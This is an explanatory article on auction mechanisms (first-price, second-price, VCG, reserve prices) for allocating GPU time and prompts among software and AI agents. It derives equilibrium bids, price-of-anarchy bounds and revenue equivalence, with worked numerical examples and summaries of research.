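# First-price, second-price and Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auctions for allocating resources among automated agents

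## What has to be decided before agents can bid

An auction allocates scarce things by collecting bids and applying a fixed rule to them. Economists have analysed auctions mathematically since the early 1960s, and computer scientists have used them to allocate machine time for nearly as long. The bidders can be software agents, which are programs that bid on their own behalf or for a person or firm (the agent's principal). These agents typically bid for hours on a graphics processor (GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models), places in a queue, access to data, or tasks that somebody wants done.

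The auctioneer has to choose a payment rule, which changes what the agents have reason to bid. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, while in a second-price auction it pays the second-highest bid. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price rule to several resources at once by charging each agent the loss its presence causes the others.

### The model

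The standard model has four parts: the resources, the agents and how much they value those resources, an allocation rule that uses the bids to determine who gets what, and a payment rule that uses the same bids to determine what each agent pays. Economists call the two rules together a mechanism. David Parkes's dissertation chapter *Classic Mechanism Design* (2001) gives the formal version.

Two agents, A and B, want the same GPU hour, which is worth $10 to A and $6 to B. An agent's value is what the resource is worth to it, in money or credits. For a program, this is a number that its principal supplied or that it worked out from its instructions. The seller sees only the bids, which may differ from the values.

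Most of the theory assumes *private values*, meaning that a bidder would not change its estimate of its own value if it learned what others know. If A's principal will pay $10 for a report that takes one GPU hour to produce, A's value for the hour stays at $10 when A learns that B would pay only $6. The assumption fails if both agents want the hour to test the same trading strategy, because B's lower figure is then evidence that the strategy is worth less than A thought.

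*Quasi-linear utility* means that a bidder's gain is its value minus what it pays, u = v − p, with no budget limit. A gains $3 if it gets the hour for $7, and nothing if it loses and pays nothing. Under this formula, a dollar counts the same to a rich principal as to a poor one. Parkes adds the usual assumption that agents are indifferent to risk, so A would pay up to $5 for a one-in-two chance of the hour. The model does not cover an agent with a $10 use for the hour and only $4 in its account.

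*Welfare* is the sum of the values of those who receive the resources, and an allocation is *efficient* if no other has higher welfare. Giving the hour to A yields $10 and giving it to B yields $6, so giving it to A is efficient. The price doesn't affect welfare. If A pays $9 instead of $1, the seller gains the $8 that A's principal loses. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), in its background paper to that year's economics prize, treats creating as much value as possible in this way as the whole purpose of an auction. A seller may care more about revenue, which can conflict with efficiency.

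An auction is *truthful* if reporting one's true value is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the others bid. In a truthful auction, A could not do better than bid its true value of $10, whether B bids $6, $9 or $60. A first-price auction is not truthful because, if B bids $6, A gains $3 by bidding $7 and nothing by bidding $10.

Where no dominant strategy exists, theorists usually predict bids with a *Bayes-Nash equilibrium*, a set of bidding rules in which no bidder can increase its average gain by changing its own rule, given its beliefs about the others' values. Suppose the winner pays its own bid, and each agent believes that the other's value is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $10. Then it is an equilibrium for both agents to bid half their values. B, whose value is $6, bids $3, wins 60% of the time and gains $1.80 on average. If it bid $2 or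 $4 instead, it would gain only $1.60 on average.

These two predictions rest on very different assumptions about the bidders. A dominant strategy stays best even if the other agents are ignorant or irrational. A Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires agents to share beliefs about how values are distributed, take one another to be rational, and settle on the same equilibrium where several exist. Parkes ranks a third concept, the plain Nash equilibrium, last for this purpose, because in a one-off auction it would require each agent to know the others' actual preferences. If the agents knew those preferences, it would be odd for the designer not to know them too. Even the shared beliefs in the Bayes-Nash case are a strong assumption for programs that different firms built and trained separately.

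### Why the designer has to ask, and why the answers may be false

The seller holds an auction because it does not know that the hour is worth $10 to A and $6 to B. If it did, it could simply give the hour to A. Each value is stored in a separate program, depends on what that agent's principal wants done that day, and may have changed since yesterday.

Simply asking both agents what the hour is worth does not solve this. If the seller gives the hour free to whichever agent names the larger figure, each does best to name an enormous one, and the answers are useless. If the seller instead charges the winner the figure it named, A has a reason to name less than $10. If A goes as low as $5 while B honestly reports $6, the hour goes to the wrong agent. Parkes makes the general point that agents have no reason to report truthfully when a designer simply collects their reports and implements whatever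 would be best if those reports were true.

The economist William Vickrey described the same difficulty in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). He imagined a public agency that handled all trade in a commodity. To find the right price, the agency would need reports from buyers and sellers, who would have an incentive to understate how much they meant to buy or sell in order to move the price in their favor. He proposed basing each trader's payment on the reports so that a false report could cost the trader money and could not directly earn any. But the agency would pay out more to sellers than it took in from buyers, and Vickrey doubted that anyone could justify running the scheme in full.

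He found the prospects much better for a single indivisible object, which he proposed to award to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid. This is the second-price auction. The same article contains the equilibrium analysis behind the half-your-value example above.

### From public economics to processor time

The C and G in VCG stand for Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who extended Vickrey's principle beyond the sale of goods. Clarke applied it to decisions about public goods in 1971, and Groves applied it to the running of teams in 1973.

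Ivan Sutherland's *A futures market in computer time* (1968) describes an auction for time on a shared computer. The price moved with demand, and the organisers controlled users' relative priority so that more important projects got better access. Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988) treats processor scheduling as an auction in which the bidders are programs.

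Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) then built Spawn, a working system of this kind. They wanted a market because data in a large network changes too quickly and sits in too many places for a central controller to plan in detail. People with idle workstations offered slices of processor time, usually a minute long in the experiments, and other people's programs bought them. On each machine, an auction process accepted sealed bids until the current slice was about to end, then sold the next slice to the highest bidder at the price of the second-highest bid, or gave it away free if there was only one bidder.

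In Spawn, human system administrators negotiated how much money each user received, although users could also earn money by selling time on their own machines. A user's main program funded its subtasks, which could fund their own subtasks. In fairness tests, several copies of a large simulation competed with different levels of funding, and each subtask bid all its money in the auction with the earliest free time slice. Waldspurger and colleagues found that processor time was divided among the applications roughly in proportion to their funding, which was their definition of a fair result.

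That is a good result for a scheduler but a weak test of an auction, because a subtask that bids its whole account reveals only its budget, which reflects earlier decisions by administrators and parent programs. The runs therefore give no evidence on whether the second-price rule can get true values from agents that would profit from hiding them. The group also did not try to protect the system against users who forged currency or tried to cheat in other ways.

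At the end of the decade, computer scientists began to study agents that do have something to hide. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2001; preliminary version 1999), Nisan and Ronen assume that participants follow their own interest and will manipulate the algorithm if they benefit from doing so. They therefore attach payments to the algorithm, so that each participant does best by behaving as the designer wishes. Nisan and Ronen applied the economists' standard tools to finding the shortest path through a network, and then to scheduling tasks, where those tools were not enough.

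Google also used regular auctions to allocate computing capacity, with users bidding for long-term quotas (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2009, *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters*). It set higher minimum prices for busier clusters to steer bids towards idle ones.

Two firms that sold GPU capacity by auction in 2026 chose different payment rules. Mithril's *Spot auction mechanics* describes a blind second-price auction adapted for selling several identical machines. In its worked example, six customers bid $23, $21, $16, $13, $12 and $8 an hour for three machines; the top three win and each pays $13, the highest losing bid. Computable's *Buy GPU hours for the exact weeks you need* (2026) announced a sealed auction in which winners pay what they bid. It offered machines with Nvidia's H100 chips by the week, from August to the following January,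 and bidding was to close on July 31. Both firms take bids from customers in general and make no special provision for AI agents. Meta plans to auction computing capacity but has not yet done so. Mark Zuckerberg told investors on the company's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that charging businesses by results would, over time, let it "run an efficient auction over our compute".

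### Auctions among AI agents, and how much each one starts with

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect AI agents to trade with one another at a speed and scale that people cannot supervise directly. They propose auctions as one way to settle conflicts between agents whose users want the same thing. The agents would bid for shared resources, which might include computing power, proprietary datasets and high-priority slots for running tasks. Each user would receive the same initial amount of a virtual currency, and the agents' bids would determine prices.

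The equal start matters because welfare is measured by what each principal would pay, which depends partly on how much money they have. Suppose A's principal is a large firm that would pay $10 to have some advertising images an hour sooner, and B's principal is a student who needs the hour to finish a thesis and can spare $6. Giving the hour to the firm maximises welfare in dollars. If the student had more money, she might offer $12, and the efficient allocation would give her the hour, though it would be no more useful to her than before. An auction that maximises welfare in dollars takes the existing distribution of dollars as given. Tomašev and colleagues want to change that distribution before holding the auction.

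They take the idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, along with his standard for judging the result, the *envy test*. An allocation passes if no user would prefer another user's resources and leftover currency to their own. Suppose agents A and B each have 100 credits and bid for one GPU hour, which is worth 80 credits to A and 50 to B. If A wins at a price p, A ends with the hour and 100 − p credits, and B keeps 100 credits. A does not envy B as long as p is at most 80, and B does not envy A as long as p is at least 50. Any price from 50 to 80 therefore passes, including the 50 that A would pay in a second-price auction with honest bids. If A instead starts with 300 credits and pays 50, A ends with the hour and 250 credits. B values that combination at 300 credits but has only 100, so B envies A. The envy comes from the unequal starting budgets, and no price near the two agents' values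 for the hour removes it.

Some inequalities remain even when agents start equal. Tomašev and colleagues concede that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly or get more out of the same resource, and that people without agents are not represented in the market. A payment rule that makes the auction truthful removes the advantage of clever bidding, because an agent can then bid optimally by reporting its value, without modelling its rivals. The stronger agent may still put the resource to better use or judge its value more accurately. Fairness can also reduce welfare, and economists call the difference between the highest attainable welfare and the welfare of the fair allocation the price of fairness.

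The designer must also decide what the credits can buy. If users can exchange them freely for dollars, the equal start ends as soon as a wealthy user buys more. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want regulation, perhaps with human oversight, of exchanges between agent currencies and ordinary ones. If the credits buy nothing outside the auction, an agent gains nothing from credits it never spends, so they are a budget rather than money in the model's sense. *Tycoon*, a 2004 system for sharing computers among users, relied on such a limited budget to encourage honest bids. The idea was that a user who overstates one need has less left for the next.

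A budget discourages exaggeration, but it also violates the assumption of quasi-linear utility. If an agent with 100 credits for the week pays 50 for today's hour, it has 50 left and cannot buy tomorrow's more urgent hour at a price of 60. Its best bid today therefore depends on what it expects the others to bid tomorrow, even in an auction where bidding truthfully would be best if today's hour were the only one for sale.

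## Running a first-price auction and predicting the bids

A first-price auction is easy to run, since the operator only has to find the highest sealed bid and charge the winner that amount. Bidding is harder because an agent cannot choose a good bid without predicting what the others will bid.

An agent that bids its full value gains nothing even when it wins, because it pays exactly what the resource is worth to it. It therefore has to bid below its value, which economists call *shading*. A lower bid gains more when it wins, but wins less often. An agent with value v that bids b gains on average

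(v − b) × (probability that b wins),

and it wants the b that makes this product largest. Vickrey set out the trade-off for the Dutch auction, in which the auctioneer calls out falling prices until somebody accepts one. A bidder in that auction learns nothing about its rivals until it is too late to act, so its choice of when to accept is the same problem as choosing a sealed bid.

### Deriving the equilibrium bid

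Suppose n agents compete, and their values are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Let F(x) be the probability that an agent's value is x or less. For example, if values are spread evenly between $0 and $10, F($6) is 0.6. The task is to find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which every agent uses the same bidding rule, s(v).

In such an equilibrium an agent's bid rises with its value, as Rasmusen (2006) proves in lecture notes on auctions, so the agent with the highest value wins. An agent with value v therefore wins when all n − 1 rivals have lower values, which happens with probability F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. Its average gain U(v) is

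U(v) = F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ × (v − s(v)).

This equation contains two unknowns, the gain and the bid. A second equation comes from the envelope theorem, a result in calculus about quantities that somebody has already optimised, which Brown University's *The Envelope Theorem* (2025) applies to auctions. Let the agent's value rise by one cent. If the agent leaves its bid alone, it gains an extra cent in every auction it wins, so its average gain rises by a cent times its probability of winning. The agent will also want to adjust its bid slightly, but this adds practically nothing, because close to the best bid a small change hardly affects the average gain. U therefore grows at the rate F(v)ⁿ⁻¹. An agent with value zero gains nothing, so adding up the growth from zero to v gives

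U(v) = ∫₀ᵛ F(t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt.

Setting the two expressions for U(v) equal and solving for the bid gives

s(v) = v − [∫₀ᵛ F(t)ⁿ⁻¹ dt] / F(v)ⁿ⁻¹.

The term after the minus sign is the amount of shading. Equivalently, each agent assumes it has the highest value, works out the strongest rival's average value in that case, and bids that amount.

With values spread evenly between 0 and 1, F(t) = t. The integral is vⁿ/n, dividing it by vⁿ⁻¹ leaves v/n, and the bid is

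s(v) = v − v/n = v(n − 1)/n.

The derivation proves that any equilibrium of this kind must take this form, but not that these bids are an equilibrium. We can check this directly in the uniform case. If every rival bids (n − 1)/n of its value, a bid of b beats any one of them with probability nb/(n − 1), and beats them all with that probability raised to the power n − 1. The agent's average gain is then proportional to (v − b)bⁿ⁻¹, which peaks at b = v(n − 1)/n, so the agent does best by bidding the same fraction of its value as its rivals do.

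As the number of rivals grows, an agent shades its bid less and earns less profit. Suppose values run from $0 to $10 and an agent's value is $8. Against one rival, it bids $4, wins 80% of the time and gains an average of $3.20 per auction. Against nine rivals, it bids $7.20, wins 13% of the time and gains an average of about 11 cents per auction.

This equilibrium is efficient because every agent shades by the same rule, so the order of the bids matches the order of the values. It is also the only equilibrium when all values are drawn independently from one distribution, according to the survey *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016). The seller collects the second-highest value on average, which matters when comparing this rule with the second-price rule.

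### What the agent has to know

The bid depends on n and F, and both are facts about the other agents. Suppose the agent with the $8 value believes it has one rival when it actually has nine. It bids $4, and the nine rivals each bid 90% of their values. It wins about 0.07% of the time, instead of the 13% it would have won by bidding $7.20. If it believes it has nine rivals when it has only one, it bids $7.20 against a rival that never bids more than $5. It wins every time, but gains 80 cents where it could have averaged $3.20.

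A wrong belief about the distribution also costs money. Suppose high values are more common than low ones, so that F(x) = (x/10)². With two agents, the formula then gives a bid of two-thirds of the value. An agent with a value of $6 should bid $4, but it will bid only $3 if it assumes that values are spread evenly.

Vickrey pointed out that bidders can do without the shared beliefs that a Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires. A bidder does not need to know its rivals' values or reasoning if it knows how their bids are distributed, which it could learn by watching enough similar auctions. Computable, whose pay-as-bid sale covers GPU time through January, promised to publish every clearing price after settlement, which would give bidders in a later sale data for their estimates. Past prices are a guide only while the other agents keep bidding as they did, and an agent entering a new market has no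 past prices to use.

### Agents of different strength

In most markets for computing, some bidders are known to be stronger than others. A large firm's agent may regularly have more valuable uses for a machine than a student's agent. The agents then shade their bids by different amounts, so the one with the less valuable use can win.

The standard example has two agents. The weak agent's value is spread evenly between $0 and $1 and the strong agent's between $0 and $2. The equilibrium is easiest to write backwards, giving the value that lies behind each bid b:

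weak agent: v = 2b / (1 + 0.75b²)

strong agent: v = 2b / (1 − 0.75b²)

These formulas are a special case of those that Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, credit to Griesmer and colleagues (1967). Both agents bid between zero and 67 cents. By the first formula, a weak agent bids 50 cents when its value is $0.84. By the second, a strong agent makes the same bid when its value is $1.23.

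Against a rival of its own kind, each of these agents would bid half its value, which is 42 cents for the weak one and about 62 cents for the strong one. Here the weak agent bids more because its opponent is stronger, and the strong agent bids less because its opponent is weaker. If the weak agent's value rises to $0.86, it bids just under 52 cents, beats the strong agent's 50 cents, and wins a machine worth $1.23 to its rival. That outcome loses 37 cents of welfare, or 30% of what was available.

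Such losses are less serious on average than this case suggests. Across all pairs of values, the wrong agent wins one auction in twelve. This usually happens when the two values are close, so the auction still achieves about 98% of the best possible welfare.

When agents' values come from different distributions, their equilibrium bids solve a system of differential equations that usually has no closed-form solution. Kaplan and Zamir solved it for two agents whose values follow any two uniform distributions, with or without a minimum bid. They found that a minimum bid can change which agent bids more aggressively, so that one does at some values and the other does at the rest.

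Small changes in the agents' values can also change the character of the equilibrium. Jin and Lu (2022), in *First Price Auction is 1 − 1/e² Efficient*, compare two cases in which everybody knows one agent's value and the other agent's value is spread evenly between $0 and $1. If the known value is $2, there is an equilibrium in which that agent always bids $1 and always wins, which is efficient. If the known value is $1, no equilibrium is fully efficient. In the simplest one, the agent has to pick its bid at random between 50 and 75 cents, since a rival could narrowly outbid any predictable amount. A rival with a value of 75 cents then bids about 67 cents and wins 55% of the time. Jin and Lu add that no computationally efficient general method was known for finding even approximate equilibria from the agents' value distributions. An operator therefore usually can't work out how much efficiency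 will be lost to shading by solving for the bids.

### The price of anarchy

Computer scientists got round this by asking how much welfare an equilibrium can lose. The *price of anarchy* is the lowest ratio of equilibrium welfare to the best possible welfare across all cases. For a single item, those cases cover any number of agents, any distribution of their values and any equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 1 means that no equilibrium loses any welfare.

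For first-price auctions, the ratio is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. The proof, which Syrgkanis and Tardos published in 2013, doesn't require knowing the equilibrium bids. Roughgarden and colleagues introduce it with a simpler version, which shows that the ratio is at least 50%.

Suppose the agents are in equilibrium, and let p be the winning bid. If an agent with value v bid v/2 instead, it would either win and gain v/2, or lose because p was at least v/2. In both cases it would gain at least v/2 − p, and never less than zero. We can use the first bound for the agent with the highest value and the second for all the others. If each agent switched while the others kept their equilibrium bids, the gains from these separate switches would therefore add up to at least half the highest value, minus p. In equilibrium, no agent can increase its average gain by switching, so the agents'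 actual gains add up to at least as much on average. Welfare is the agents' gains plus the seller's revenue, which is p, so average welfare is at least half the average highest value.

This works even if no agent knows that it has the highest value, because the alternative bid depends only on the agent's own value.

A better alternative bid raises the guarantee to 63%. The agent chooses its bid b at random between zero and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − b), which makes higher bids more likely. When a bid of b wins, the agent gains v − b, and multiplying this gain by the density gives 1. Its average gain against a highest rival bid of p is therefore the length of the range of winning bids, (1 − 1/e)v − p. For example, an agent with a value of $10 would bid up to $6.32, and if the highest rival bid were $4, it would gain $2.32 on average. The rest of the argument still holds with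 63% in place of 50%.

The proof does not require the agents' values to be independent, so it covers agents whose values rise and fall together, for instance because they run similar models or serve similar clients. For such correlated values, 63% is the best possible guarantee, since researchers have constructed an example that reaches it.

The guarantee also holds when an operator sells several machines at once in separate first-price auctions, provided that each agent wants only one machine and the agents' values are independent. In this setting, agents can also lose welfare by failing to coordinate. Suppose two agents each value either of two machines at $1, and each may bid on only one. In one equilibrium, they choose machines at random. Half the time they choose the same one and leave the other idle, so average welfare is $1.50 out of a possible $2. With many agents and equally many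 machines, average welfare falls towards 63% of the maximum.

For a single item and independent values, the guarantee is much better. Earlier papers had placed the price of anarchy between 74.3% and 86.9%, and Jin and Lu proved that it is exactly 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%. Their worst case has one strong agent, whose value is always 1, and many weak agents, whose highest value varies between 0 and about 0.73. Each weak agent has little chance of winning, but their highest bid is hard to predict, and the strong agent, who never bids more than about 0.46, sometimes loses to one of them. The auction loses at most 13.5% of welfare, which Jin and Lu suggest may be acceptable given its other merits.

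### AI agents bidding for prompts

A guarantee of 63% would not reassure the operator of a real market, and the 86.5% guarantee assumes that bidders' values are independent. That may not be true of AI agents, because a prompt that is hard for one is probably hard for all of them. In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) ask how much the guarantee improves in a market where AI agents bid for the right to answer each user's prompt. The highest bidder pays its bid to the platform, answers the prompt, and collects a reward that depends on the quality of the answer. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its cost of answering.

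Most recent designs for such markets use truthful auctions. Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research see practical advantages in the first-price rule. The winner can check the price because it is the winner's own bid, whereas in a second-price auction the winner has to trust the platform's report of another agent's bid. A simple agent that bids less than its expected reward minus its cost also makes a profit on average whenever it wins.

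The main result concerns markets with a *competitive floor*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − ε, at least m agents value the prompt at some fraction α of the average best value. This could well happen if several developers sell models of similar ability, or if cheap models closely imitate the best ones.

In the simplest case, two agents always clear the floor. Suppose the floor is $5 and the winning bid is sometimes only $4. The two agents cannot both be winning, and a loser could bid slightly more than $4 for a prompt worth at least $5 to it. Bids that low therefore cannot survive in equilibrium, and the winning bid is always at least as high as the floor. That secures all the welfare up to the floor. The earlier argument, with the random bids starting at the floor instead of at zero, secures 63% of the welfare above it. Together they guarantee a share of

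(1 − 1/e) + α/e

of the best possible welfare. If the floor is half the average best value, the guarantee is 82%.

In practice only one model may be good at an unusual prompt. An agent that suspects it has no serious rival will shade more, and the winning bid can drop below the floor. The general theorem subtracts a penalty for this:

(1 − 1/e) + α × [1/e − S],  where S = [εᵐ⁻¹(m − (m − 1)ε)]^(1/m).

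If S is greater than 1/e, the bracket counts as zero and the guarantee stays at 63%. The penalty is severe when there are few competitors. If the agents clear 90% of the average best value 90% of the time, the guarantee is still 63% with two agents, but rises to 74% with four and 84% with sixteen.

Agents' values may move together across prompts because some prompts are harder than others, yet be nearly independent once every agent has seen the prompt. Trivedi and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the 86.5% guarantee still holds approximately in that case, but the theorem does not quantify the approximation. As evidence of near-independence, they report that the text of the prompt explained 67% of the variation in a model's value, and that adding a rival model's value explained only another 5 percentage points. They concede that this does not establish the near-independence the theorem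 requires, and that their way of estimating values favours the prompt as a predictor.

To test a less abstract market, they simulated auctions with 110 of the 112 language models in EmbedLLM, a dataset of more than 30,000 prompts and the models' scored answers. A model's value for a prompt was its estimated chance of answering correctly, based on the 16 most similar prompts, minus a cost proportional to the model's size. They sorted the prompts into 20 clusters. Each bidder knew the cluster and its own value for the prompt, but only the distribution of its rivals' values and bids in that cluster.

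They then computed approximate equilibria. Each bidder started by bidding its values, then repeatedly moved its bids towards the best response to the others until the bids settled. Since a market can have several equilibria, they also looked for one with low welfare. In this "adversarial" version, each bidder chose the response that reduced welfare the most while still earning at least 95% of the profit from its best response.

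The table compares the welfare from the auction with that from simpler ways of choosing a model, each as a share of the welfare from always picking the model with the highest value. The last column shows the cluster of prompts on which each method did worst.

| Method | All prompts | Worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
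| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random model | 54.2% | 8.3% |

The competitive-floor theorem guarantees only 79.9% for this market, so even the improved bound is conservative. The auction outperforms the cluster method because bids can reflect differences between individual prompts. A specialist can outbid the usual leader on the prompts where the leader is weak, while a method that uses only the cluster cannot distinguish those prompts from the rest. The simulation favors the auction because it measures welfare with the same estimates that the models use to bid, so it leaves out any errors in the models' estimates of their own ability.

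With 110 bidders, the best one nearly always has a close rival. Trivedi and colleagues therefore also built four markets of four models each. The best available model was worth about the same on average in each market, but the competition differed. The losses below are from adversarial equilibria.

| Models in the market | Runner-up's value below the best | Winner's shading | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
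| Four similar generalists | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four generalists with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
| One generalist, three niche models | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |
| Two generalists, two niche models | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |

The market with one generalist resembles Jin and Lu's worst case, in which a dominant bidder has room to shade its bids but sometimes loses to weaker ones. Replacing one niche model with a second generalist cut the loss from 5.1% to 0.8%, even though half the bidders were still weak. The winners in the market with two generalists shaded by 22.3%, but welfare suffers only when agents shade by different enough amounts to change who wins.

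An operator can supply the missing competition by entering its own model, announcing that model's value for each prompt and bidding exactly that amount, which acts as a minimum price. In simulated markets of the strongest model and five random rivals, the average result was already about 98% of the best possible welfare. Moving the platform's model into the top half of the ranking improved the worst adversarial outcomes from 94% to 96%. Another way is to exclude weak models before the bidding. Mild filtering helped slightly in the worst cases, but strict filtering reduced welfare because it excluded models that would have been the best choice for some prompts.

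The models named in the four small markets are open ones released around 2023 and 2024, such as Yi-34B-Chat and Gemma-2B-it, so the percentages are weak evidence about the gaps between today's agents. The method for finding equilibria starts from honest bids and mostly lowers them, and Trivedi and colleagues note that it may miss equilibria that cannot be reached this way. They do not consider the platform's revenue, and they assume that an agent profits only by serving the user. An agent that could earn money by placing an advertisement in its answer might outbid a better agent.

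Every price-of-anarchy guarantee applies only to bidders that play an equilibrium, as Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge, and this is its most important limit. Agents that follow a rule of thumb or are still learning, including those that learn to bid low, may do better or much worse. Suppose an agent with a value of $10 always bids a tenth of its value, and its only rival bids its true value of $1.50. The rival wins, and 85% of the possible welfare is lost. This does not contradict the 63% guarantee, because the two agents were not in equilibrium. The first could have gained more than $8 by bidding $1.60.

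## Running a second-price auction and deciding when to prefer it

In a second-price auction the winner pays the second-highest bid, so if A bids $10 for a GPU hour and B bids $6, A gets the hour for $6. The operator runs it in almost the same way as a first-price auction, but bidding is much easier for the agents because none of them can do better than bid what the hour is worth to it.

### Why honest bidding is best

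An agent's bid determines whether it wins, but if it wins, it pays the highest rival bid. Suppose the hour is worth $10 to A, and A considers bidding $7 or $13 instead of $10. The table gives A's gain at four levels of the highest rival bid.

| Highest rival bid | A bids $7 | A bids $10 | A bids $13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $4 | $4 | $4 |
| $9 | $0 | $1 | $1 |
| $12 | $0 | $0 | −$2 |
| $15 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

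A never does worse by bidding its true value of $10 than by bidding $7 or $13. If the highest rival bid is $9, bidding $7 loses A an hour that it could have had for $9. If the highest rival bid is $12, bidding $13 makes A pay $12 for an hour worth $10 to it.

The general proof uses the same cases. Let v be the agent's value, b a false bid and r the highest rival bid. If r is below both v and b, the agent wins and pays r with either bid, and if r is above both, it loses with either bid. The false bid changes the outcome only when r lies between v and b. If b is below v, the agent loses a resource it could have bought for less than v. If b is above v, the agent wins but pays more than v.

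The proof requires private values and quasi-linear utility, but not risk neutrality. Whatever the rivals bid, an agent does at least as well by bidding its true value as by bidding anything else, so even a risk-averse agent has no reason to bid differently.

### What the agents no longer need to know

Under the first-price rule, the agent with the $8 value had to bid $4 against one rival and $7.20 against nine, and guessing the number of rivals wrong cost it most of its profit. In a second-price auction it bids $8 in both cases, and its average profit equals that of a first-price bidder that guesses right. A firm can therefore use an agent in an unfamiliar market, provided the agent knows what the resource is worth to it.

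The agent with the highest value also wins when the agents differ in strength. In the earlier example, a weak agent won a machine worth $0.86 to it and $1.23 to its strong rival. Under the second-price rule, the strong agent bids $1.23, wins, and pays $0.86.

### Other equilibria, and bids meant to hurt a rival

Honest bidding is only *weakly* dominant: it is never worse than another bid but often no better, so other equilibria are possible. Suppose B, whose value is $6, bids $20, and A, whose value is $10, bids zero. B gets the hour free. A would have to pay $20 to win it, so neither bidder can gain by changing its bid. The seller earns nothing and 40% of the possible welfare is lost. If B's value were 10 cents, the loss would be 99%, so second-price auctions have no guarantee like the 63% one for first-price equilibria if such equilibria are counted.

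This outcome is unlikely in a one-off auction. A risks nothing by bidding $10, and if it does, B pays $10 for an hour it values at $6. The threat is more believable when the same agents meet every day and B can afford some early losses to show that it will carry out the threat.

An agent may also overbid to make a rival pay more. Nebel, Becker-Asano and Wölfl (2014), in their lecture slides *Multiagent Systems*, list such anti-social behaviour as a problem of the second-price rule. Suppose B values the item at $6 and knows that A will bid $10. B can bid $9.90 instead of $6, and A pays $3.90 more. B loses nothing if A bids $10 as expected, but if A bids only $8, B wins and loses $2.

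The proof of truthfulness doesn't cover this case because it assumes that B cares only about its own purchase. B may also benefit when A pays more, either because their firms compete for customers or because both agents have limited weekly credits and A's spending today makes tomorrow's hour cheaper for B.

### Revenue equivalence

In the standard model, second-price and first-price auctions earn the seller the same revenue on average, because agents bid more when the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Take two agents whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a second-price auction, both bid their true values and the seller collects the lower value, which averages 1/3. In a first-price auction, each bids half its value and the seller collects half the higher value. The higher value averages 2/3, so the seller again averages 1/3.

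This is a case of the *revenue equivalence theorem*, which assumes that agents are indifferent to risk and have private values drawn independently from one distribution. Under these assumptions, average revenue is the same in every auction where, at equilibrium, the agent with the highest value wins and an agent with value zero gains nothing.

The derivation of the first-price bid already contains most of the proof. It used the envelope theorem to calculate an agent's average gain from its chances of winning, without using the payment rule. Two auctions that always choose the same winner therefore give the agents the same average gains. They also create the same welfare, and the seller's revenue is that welfare minus the agents' gains, so the seller's average revenue is the same in both auctions.

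Revenue varies more from sale to sale under the second-price rule than under the first-price rule. With two agents and values up to $10, both rules average $3.33 per sale, but the standard deviation is $2.36 under the second-price rule and $1.18 under the first-price rule. An operator with fixed bills to pay may prefer the first-price rule for its steadier income.

The revenue equivalence theorem depends on its assumptions, including that agents are risk-neutral. Risk-averse agents bid closer to their true values in a first-price auction, because they accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. Their second-price bids stay the same, so the first-price auction earns the seller more.

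Revenue equivalence also fails when the agents differ in strength. With the weak and the strong agent, equilibrium bids in the first-price auction bring in 45.9 cents on average, against 41.7 cents from honest bids in the second-price auction. The seller in this example earns 10% more from the first-price rule, even though the agent with the lower value sometimes wins.

The ranking can reverse if agents try to maximise return on investment, the ratio of profit to price, instead of profit. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, point out that agents bidding for advertisers have this goal because an advertiser usually gives its agent a fixed budget and does not want any of it back. Bichler and colleagues found that the second-price rule earns more from such agents when competition is low, and that the difference shrinks as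 competition grows.

An example with three agents whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $10 shows the effect. If two rivals bid half their values, the third agent's bid of b wins with a probability proportional to b². If that agent's value is v, its average return is proportional to b² × (v − b)/b, or b(v − b), which peaks at b = v/2. Bidding half is therefore an equilibrium, whereas agents that maximise profit would bid two-thirds of their values. The first-price seller averages $3.75. In a second-price auction these agents still bid their full values, since they want every purchase that makes a profit, and the seller averages $5. The journal version of the paper describes this as a theoretical channel in a simplified market whose conditions do not change.

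### Reserve prices

A *reserve price* is the lowest price the seller will accept for the resource. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the reserve or the second-highest bid, whichever is larger. The reserve acts like one more rival bid, so honest bidding remains best as long as the seller sets the reserve in advance.

Suppose two agents have values spread evenly between $0 and $10, and the seller sets a reserve of $5. Half the time, only one agent's value exceeds $5, and that agent pays $5. A quarter of the time, both values exceed $5, and the winner pays $6.67 on average. In the remaining quarter, the hour goes unsold. The reserve raises average revenue from $3.33 to $4.17 but lowers welfare by 12.5%, because some hours that agents wanted go unused.

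To find the reserve that maximises revenue, consider raising it from r by one cent. The seller gains a cent if an agent would have paid r and will also pay the extra cent. It loses r if the agent's value lies within that cent. With F(r) again the probability that an agent's value is r or less, and f the probability density of values, the gain and the loss balance when

r = [1 − F(r)] / f(r).

For values spread evenly between $0 and $10, this gives r = 10 − r, so r is $5. The formula does not include the number of agents, so the best reserve is $5 whether two or twenty agents bid.

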